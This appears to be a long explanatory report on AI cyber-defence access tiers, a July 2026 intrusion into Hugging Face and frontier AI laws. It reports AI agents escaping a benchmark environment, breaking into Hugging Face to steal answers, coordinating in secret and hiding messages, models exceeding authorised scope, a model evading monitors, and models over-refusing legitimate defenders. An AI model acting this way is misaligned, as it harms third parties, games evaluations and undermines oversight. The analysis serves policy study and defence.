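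OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the tiers differ. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login, and measured how often each model completed them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

In one published example, the request is for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without Blue access. The request mentions no client, contract or test machine, and criminals want such tools because stolen cookies can let them into other people's accounts. Since nothing in the request's wording justified helping, OpenAI was relying on checks it had made before the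 customer typed anything.

### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to get this rating.

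Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from two long tests in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. In one, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combining them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that the test version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into greater control over it in less than 12 hours.

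Outside testing by the security company Irregular gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is also unclear whether two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory count as "many" critical systems. The rating was therefore partly a judgement, but it was reasonable because underestimating Astra would have been much more dangerous than overestimating it. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy network supports the rating.

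The rating measures Astra's capabilities, and OpenAI separately limits what the model can return. At launch, for users outside trusted access, OpenAI's monitors blocked large-scale vulnerability searches by agents and the development of chained exploits. Ordinary users could still get help reviewing code and writing patches. The stricter setting for higher-risk accounts blocked most dual-use help.

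OpenAI first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work and planned to extend this access through Blue later, so even vetted defenders had to wait. Before the release, OpenAI warned that its checks would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cybersecurity model of the year, on 5 November. The company says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of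 it. A similar study in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol, produced less than a fifth as many exploits.

Researchers using the model produced these, so they aren't evidence of what it would do alone. They do explain why OpenAI was cautious about who could use it. OpenAI gave access to only a few approved Red customers at launch and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks.

### What each tier provides

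OpenAI's help page for Daybreak sets out the current arrangement, which the table simplifies.

| Access | Models and safeguards | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with full safeguards | Ordinary users |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra | Approved organisations and individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on general models, including Astra, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisations with separate approval |
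| Red with model approval | The same, plus GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model |

A Blue customer who uses Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol gets the same safeguards as everyone else. Most vetted defenders therefore choose between a less capable model that refuses few requests and the newest one, which refuses many. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue customers the looser setting for Astra, and Shao reports that OpenAI widened early testing of this in November.

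To apply for Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI then switches off password and email sign-in for that account. Organisations describe their security work and what they want the models for. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Neither meeting the requirements nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

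After a company is approved, an administrator still has to allow particular employees or projects to use Daybreak, and users generally have to switch it on for their requests. This keeps the looser settings from applying to the company's other work. Customers for GPT-6 Cyber face further checks, including limits on which internet addresses their software may connect from.

OpenAI still monitors approved users. Like Anthropic, it uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations for a second model to judge, and for some higher-risk uses it can pause an answer until a separate check finishes. Trusted users get more latitude, but OpenAI blocks the most dangerous categories for them too.

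OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's activity. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead to a review, tighter limits or a ban. They can also lead to an invitation to apply for trusted access, because a diligent defender's account may show the same pattern as an attacker's.

### Proving that a flaw is exploitable

Suppose the furniture shop receives a report that a malformed photo crashes the program that handles customers' uploads. The crash might be only a nuisance, or an attacker might be able to use it to take over the server. To find out, the shop's engineer asks a model for a program that tests whether the crash can be used that way.

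OpenAI measures this skill with a benchmark called ExploitGym, which contains 869 known vulnerabilities. For each one, the model gets the code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use them to build an exploit that runs code on a remote test machine. The model gets no credit for partial progress, and a second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. The benchmark measures ability, so the engineer can't tell from a high score whether the model will agree to help.

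With standard access, the model probably won't write a proof of concept for the engineer. In OpenAI's tests of proof-of-concept requests, Astra completed 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5%. The engineer could still expect help reading the code and writing a patch, but the model might refuse some of that too if OpenAI had marked the account as higher-risk.

If the engineer has Blue access, they should use GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 90% of these requests in the same tests. Astra completed 92% when OpenAI tested it with Blue's looser settings, but most Blue customers can't yet use those settings with Astra. It is also unclear whether Blue access covers the request, because OpenAI's help page lists writing proof-of-concept exploits under Red.

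Red access would settle that, and would let the engineer use GPT-5.6-Cyber, or use Astra with fewer refusals. Red access matters more for the next question, whether an attacker could combine this flaw with others to reach the payment database. This question resembles the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. Astra completed only 3.5% of those, even with Blue's settings. GPT-6 Cyber would be the strongest choice if OpenAI had approved the shop for it.

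A small shop is unlikely to get access to Red. The engineer can't apply as an individual, and the shop would have to convince OpenAI that it needed a model for advanced attacks. It might do better to hire a security firm, since OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that approved partners can use Blue or Red in products and services for their own customers.

For a single flaw, the refusal may not hurt the shop much, because it can install the patch without proof. Proof is more valuable to a team with fifty reports and time to fix five. Blue gives that team most of what it needs and withholds mainly outputs that would help carry an attack further. This limit seems fairly sensible based on OpenAI's figures, but those come from the company's own tests and don't cover how often it rejects honest applicants.

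### Maintainers and defenders abroad

The open-source developers who most need the model's help may be the least likely to get it. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026), a software teacher accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a useful head start. But those companies depend on open-source software, often written by people with no security budget, who will have to deal with whatever flaws the models find. Open-weight models are only months behind, so anyone excluded now may soon face attackers with similar tools.

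OpenAI responds that it tries to reach defenders widely and in stages. Individuals can apply for Blue, and Patch the Planet is meant for open-source projects. With Blue's settings, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Those activities make up most of a maintainer's security work. This works well for a volunteer who passes the checks and can afford a subscription and a security key, but it does less for projects where nobody has time to review the patches.

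OpenAI says it is restricting access in "high-risk jurisdictions", which makes access harder for honest maintainers who live there. American export law is less strict in one respect, since it allows the researcher in Chicago to explain her exploit to the Chinese manufacturer that has to fix the flaw. But OpenAI might still deny that manufacturer's engineers access to the tools to test the fix.

Wybitul foresaw a version of this problem. Certificates common in one country may not exist in another, so Wybitul suggested manual approval for people who can't get them. Manual approval would help someone without the right certificate, but not someone OpenAI excludes because of where they live.

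### Stolen accounts and a private gatekeeper

Every approved account is a target for theft. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts, trusted users who exceed their permission, and attackers who spread a harmful project across several accounts. A physical key makes it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee from misusing an account or lending a colleague an open session.

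The most difficult case is a real security professional attacking the wrong target. OpenAI requires customers to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. It collects legal attestations, but these rely on the customer's honesty. Monitoring may detect a tester moving from one company's network to another's, but a consultant with two clients would look the same. A signed list of permitted targets for each job would bring the check closer to the legal question of whether the tester had permission, though attackers could forge that too.

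Linking dangerous requests to real names also creates a sensitive record. Wybitul warns about surveillance and leaks. A spy would value a list of which companies are testing which flaws. Customers can arrange for OpenAI not to retain their data, but approval for Daybreak doesn't include that arrangement.

Another question is why OpenAI should decide who counts as a defender. A private company can set terms for its own product, and OpenAI knows far more than a regulator would about what its product can do. But it also sells to the security industry, and Shao describes security as an important part of its plan to increase sales to businesses, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to nearly double this year to $51.3 billion. OpenAI's approval also lets a security firm offer services that a rejected competitor can't.

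OpenAI publishes the factors it considers but not how it weighs them, and its help page lists no way to appeal a rejection. Applicants can also turn to Anthropic's Glasswing or to Google, which offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. An applicant misjudged by one company can therefore try another, but those whom all three consider too small or too foreign have nowhere else to apply. An independent reviewer could help them while leaving the first decision to OpenAI.

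### When the output is an action

Credentials determine who may ask for something, but with an agent it also matters whether the model stays within what the user asked. An honest tester with genuine credentials might authorise attacks on two servers and find out only afterwards that the agent has also broken into a third.

This has happened in tests. On 3 August AISI told OpenAI about an exercise in which agents had to break into three linked simulated networks, with instructions that named several other systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 cases of models going beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. In July OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face's real systems during an evaluation.

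OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI cautioned in an addition to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which supports OpenAI's caution.

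OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as trained to find and prove vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Staying within scope matters more at the Red tier than at any other because the model refuses less often there, and a refusal can stop an agent that has strayed as well as a user with bad intentions.

OpenAI also monitors the actions and written reasoning of agents running on Astra, and can pause or stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can take place before it intervenes. It can't link every sequence of requests made through OpenAI's programming interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to.

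OpenAI therefore asks customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to run security agents in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. It also tells them to keep testing that isolation. This advice is sensible, since one of OpenAI's own models broke out of a browser's sandbox in 41 hours.

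## Hugging Face's responders and the refusals they met, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. When its staff asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff finished it with a Chinese model on their own machines. Critics of output controls often cite the case as evidence that such controls hurt defenders more than attackers.

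### What the responders asked for

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intruders were its own agents, which were taking the ExploitGym benchmark with their cyber safeguards reduced. Between 9 and 13 July they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

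Hugging Face knew none of this when it began investigating. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says staff first sent this material to leading models run by commercial providers. The material included real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruder used to control hacked machines, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

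That account named no models. Hugging Face published a longer one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the longer account identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". So the models did some of the work, but there is no public count of the requests they refused. Hugging Face had earlier written of "providers" in the plural, so another company's models may have refused too.

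Most of these refusals look like mistakes under Anthropic's own categories, which class log investigation and malware analysis as benign. Fable 5's usual fallback to Opus would not have solved the problem, because Hugging Face met refusals from Opus too.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Zhipu AI had released in June. It helped them decode messages that the agents had split, scrambled and compressed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed.

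Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. It says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but that compares AI with manual work, not GLM-5.2 with a Claude model that did not refuse. The lost time was presumably spent on failed requests and on setting up the replacement. Running models is Hugging Face's business, so it had the hardware and staff to switch, but a hospital might have needed far longer.

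The refusals affected the investigation more than the detection. According to extracts reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face was already stopping the intrusion when it recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine the agents had used as a base. Several of its security tools had raised alerts earlier, but nobody had connected the alerts in time. A more helpful model might not have ended the attack any sooner, but a slow investigation is still dangerous because stolen credentials keep working until someone identifies and cancels them.

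### Why incident response resembles an attack

To have a model explain what malicious code does, a responder has to give it working attack code. A criminal who has obtained someone else's tool might send the same request. To change the stolen passwords, the responder also needs a list of them and the systems each one opens. A thief would want that list to decide which system to enter next. Retracing the intruder's route produces a map of the network's weak points.

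Attackers can give a model the same explanation for a request that responders can. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defence.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show how much a stated purpose can affect whether a model refuses a request. Most of them work at Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. They wrote a request asking models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one preamble and complied when it had another.

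They want developers to ignore the preamble and judge five properties of the request: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to explain captured malware would probably do well on this test, since this is routine defensive work and contributes little to a new attack. A request to extract every working password from a log would do worse, even if it came from an honest responder.

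The scheme still depends on expert judgement. It is also applied to one request at a time, so Linder and colleagues want developers to combine it with checks across multiple requests.

### How often models refuse defenders

The most direct measurement of how often models refuse defenders is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. It used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

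| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---:|
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers sorted requests by keyword and put each one in the first category it matched, checking log analysis last. A request about logs that also mentioned malware, an exploit or a breach would have gone into another category. Hugging Face's requests would probably have counted as malware analysis or incident response.

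The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program given a numerical representation of the request's meaning scored 0.827, while one given only whether the request contained attack terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The models seem to have reacted to more than particular words, refusing requests that generally resembled harmful ones, as honest incident-response requests do.

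Claiming to be authorised did not help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that included a claim such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. People may explain themselves more when a request sounds dangerous, so the researchers also retried the same tasks with the claims removed. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which supports their suspicion that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. However, they describe no control in which they sent the original wording again, and a model may answer on a second try what it refused on the first.

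These comparisons also rest on few cases. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both attack terms and a claim of authorisation, and the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is probably an overestimate. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. When three of them checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the automatic method counted 50%. We can't use that sample to correct the overall rate, because refusals were clearly much more common in it than in the full set.

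Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. Their study shows that models refused honest defenders, but not how much the refusals hurt their defence. It also tested 2024 models, whereas Fable 5 has separate classifiers that Anthropic deliberately set to block some harmless requests.

The evidence on newer models is mostly anecdotal. In June, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8 during initial testing.

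There is also a little evidence about the refusals attackers meet. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes records of break-ins at at least 14 companies, which security researchers found. In more than 1,000 sessions, the hackers met ten policy refusals, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The researchers themselves got several from Claude while building a tool to analyse the logs.

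Ten refusals in 1,000 sessions can't be compared directly with 12.2% of requests, because a session may contain hundreds of requests. The hackers also used models older than Fable 5, and anyone the safeguards stopped early would have left fewer sessions to find. Still, the logs show that some attackers got a lot of help from hosted models with very little interference.

### Do restrictions hurt defenders more?

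In an opinion article for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, Brian Williamson draws on the incident to argue that restrictions can at best delay sophisticated attackers and at worst leave defenders with weaker tools. Williamson, a consultant whose clients include technology companies, assumes that these attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the rules say. Williamson also warns governments against shutting out Chinese open models, which would have removed the responders' fallback in this case.

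Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers can use capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage", and that this disadvantage will grow as open models improve. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that all defenders need stronger models "without restrictions, especially open ones". Delangue has an interest in this argument because Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company was more careful in its formal disclosure, where it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

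The incident supports part of this. Safeguards meant to stop attacks did obstruct the victim of one. Attackers have options that a law-abiding company lacks, such as lying about the purpose of a request or using a stolen account. A bank's lawyers may also forbid its security team to use a Chinese model.

But Hugging Face had access to the same open model as any attacker. The refusals slowed its work and perhaps made it worse, which is a smaller disadvantage than having no capable model. Williamson also overstates GLM-5.2's role by writing that it "succeeded in defusing the danger", whereas Hugging Face credits it with analysing the attack. The agents had gained administrator rights across several of Hugging Face's internal clusters by the time the company cut them off, so the case is poor evidence for Williamson's claim that AI defence matches AI offence.

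The intruders are also a bad example of attackers whom safeguards failed to restrain, because OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test. A criminal using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to get past them. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. That is fair about the responders' difficulties, but the attackers' access came from OpenAI's own laboratory.

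In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage, and that other companies have since released open-weight models with such capabilities. That advantage is therefore shrinking, while a refusal delays an honest responder as much as before.

To decide whether the restrictions do more harm than good, one would need to know how many attacks they prevented or slowed. One can't learn that from a single break-in, and prevented attacks are hard to see because there is often no victim to report them.

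### Trusted access in an emergency

The usual reply to Williamson's argument is trusted access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that the incident called for "controlled capability allocation" rather than removing the safeguards. OpenAI had set out the principle in an April action plan, promising stronger vetting and monitoring for more permissive capabilities.

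Identity checks avoid the weakness that Campbell and colleagues found in stated authorisation. This matters even more for automated defence, because a person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail and leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished.

Trusted access can come too late to help during an attack. OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme by 21 July, after Hugging Face had published its first account of the attack. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for the same purpose. Helton reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that one security practitioner waited a few days for approval, and the agents' whole campaign lasted only about four and a half days. Trusted access would have helped Hugging Face if it had been approved beforehand, but many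 companies think about incident response only after an incident.

Trusted access does not keep the evidence private either. The logs contained working credentials, and none of them left Hugging Face's systems when it used GLM-5.2. A responder using a hosted model has to send them to another company, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. This would be a good reason to have an open model ready even if hosted models never refused a legitimate request. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check such a model in advance, and noze suggests naming it in the incident response plan and testing it before it is needed.

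### Changes for responders since July

The developers have responded mainly by widening access for vetted defenders. After the incident, OpenAI urged other defenders to apply for access, and in August it listed malware analysis and incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue. Approved responders therefore have a tier meant for the kind of work Hugging Face was doing, although Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on Astra.

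On 21 August Anthropic announced plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program and to make Mythos 5 available through partners' security tools, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The drop in mistaken blocks with Fable 5.1 should also help responders who have not applied to the program.

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to expand trusted access faster, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI. It also asks AI companies to provide hands-on support. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a way for a company without prior approval to get looser safeguards within hours of discovering a break-in.

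## What frontier AI laws say about outputs

No statute specified which of Hugging Face's requests Anthropic or OpenAI should answer. But several governments have passed laws on "frontier" models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models, and Congress is considering more. Such laws can regulate the company that builds a model, the model itself, or its outputs. Most regulate the company, mainly by requiring it to assess its risks and report them.

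### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the old American control on model weights. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

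AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the definition of that term. The definition first requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Few cyberattacks have been that costly. One was NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and is commonly estimated to have cost about $10 billion.

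The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The act therefore counts advice about a weapon, but it counts hacking only when the model carries out the attack itself. The hacking rule is narrower than the legislature's opening findings, which list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers without requiring the AI to act alone.

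The act excludes information from a model if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) A California Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this exclusion by amendment, along with one for losses in share value, so a fall in a company's share price after a break-in doesn't count towards the billion dollars.

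Under SB 53, the last few words of the exclusion mean that another model's answer is not a public source. Anthropic's June defence of Fable 5 was that weaker models could find the same flaws, and its severity scale also counts weaker models as part of the baseline. That comparison is irrelevant under the law. The rule stops developers from using each other's models as an excuse, with each release making the next one's answers look ordinary. But it is a less realistic measure of what an attacker gains, since an attacker who can download an open model doesn't care whether the help comes from a model or a book.

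### A textbook explanation and a new exploit

Suppose a user asks a model how the trick with the furniture shop's receipt numbers works, and the model explains it. The exclusion applies because any web security textbook has the same explanation.

Another user asks for an exploit for an unknown flaw in payroll software that thousands of companies use, and the model writes one that works. No public source has anything similar, so the exclusion doesn't apply. But the exploit probably still doesn't fit the definition, because if the user robs the companies with it, the user has carried out the attack and the model has only helped. The result would be different if the user told an agent to find the flaw, exploit it everywhere and collect the money on its own. That would be the kind of risk the act is meant to cover if the losses could plausibly pass $1 billion.

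The act defines neither "cyberattack" nor "meaningful", and it doesn't require the supervising human to be honest. Under a literal reading, a criminal who checks each step of an agent's work is providing human supervision, so the definition covers the attack only if the criminal doesn't check. A court might well reject that reading, but a developer deciding what its framework must cover can reasonably conclude that the law focuses more on agents than on answers.

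Neither user's request would make the model's answer unlawful. The developer has to assess catastrophic risks, describe its safeguards and publish a summary when it releases the model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

Most categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without close human supervision, but nobody was hurt and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The break-in might still be reportable under the one category that doesn't require harm, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the break-in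 meets either condition is open to dispute.

SB 53 can reach answers indirectly. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If a company's framework promised that its classifiers would block working exploits for unknown flaws, and the company quietly turned them off, the state could act on the broken promise. In effect, California would be enforcing a rule about outputs that the company wrote. But the company can change that rule, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has an incentive to promise little.

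### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the ban and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", which counts a model's criminal conduct only if it occurs without meaningful human oversight.

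The textbook explanation and the payroll exploit would therefore get the same treatment in New York. The state's law differs from California's mostly in administration. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will supervise developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

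Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It too takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the same template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that passed the state Senate, repeats California's definition and its exclusion for public information almost word for word and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

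Illinois adds an annual audit by an outside firm, starting in 2028. In the Senate's text, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see the developer's unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which largely means whether it wrote a proper framework and followed it. A developer that ran every test it had promised and kept good records would pass even if its model wrote the payroll exploit for anyone who asked. The payroll companies would be poorly protected, though the public could still read what the developer had promised.

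### Cyber offence in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk" more strictly than others. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models as having it. Developers of these models must evaluate them (including by attacking them as an adversary would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

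The act's main text leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs and follows the Code can show more simply that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't must show this by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

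The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess for a model in this group. One is "cyber offence", the risk that a model enables sophisticated, large-scale attacks, for instance against critical infrastructure. A model can do this by making attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, or by making attacks much more damaging. The Code's examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing.

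The Code's uplift test covers the case that California's definition misses. A model that reliably writes payroll exploits for unskilled criminals lowers the barrier to attack, whether or not a human supervises each exploit. The textbook explanation would not matter much, because repeating widely available information doesn't lower that barrier. The Code therefore doesn't need a separate exclusion for public information.

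Signatories must test for cyber offence with methods strong enough to show what a realistic attacker could get from the model, and must usually let independent evaluators test it as well. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and may not release the model if its risk exceeds that level. The Code suggests ways to reduce the risk, including most of the methods that developers already use: removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. It doesn't require any particular one, so a company could comply by using a very strict classifier, or a looser one with strict checks on who can use the model.

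Incident reports are due sooner than in California. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce the model's risks, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, a short time for a case that would involve information requests, technical tests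 and a chance for the company to reply.

If a European user got the payroll exploit from a signatory's model, that answer alone would not break the act. The Commission would more likely ask whether the developer had tested for such answers and what it did about the results. One failure among millions of requests could be compatible with reasonable safeguards, but a failure on every tenth attempt would be hard to defend.

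### The classified threshold in the June 2026 order

American federal policy addresses models' cybersecurity capabilities more directly, but participation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the policy to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any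 "trusted partners" get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The White House had the voluntary framework ready in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret more than a month later.

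Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on published tests, and some tasks may involve unpatched flaws. The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker, because it contains the terms of a bargain between the government and a few companies that affects everyone else.

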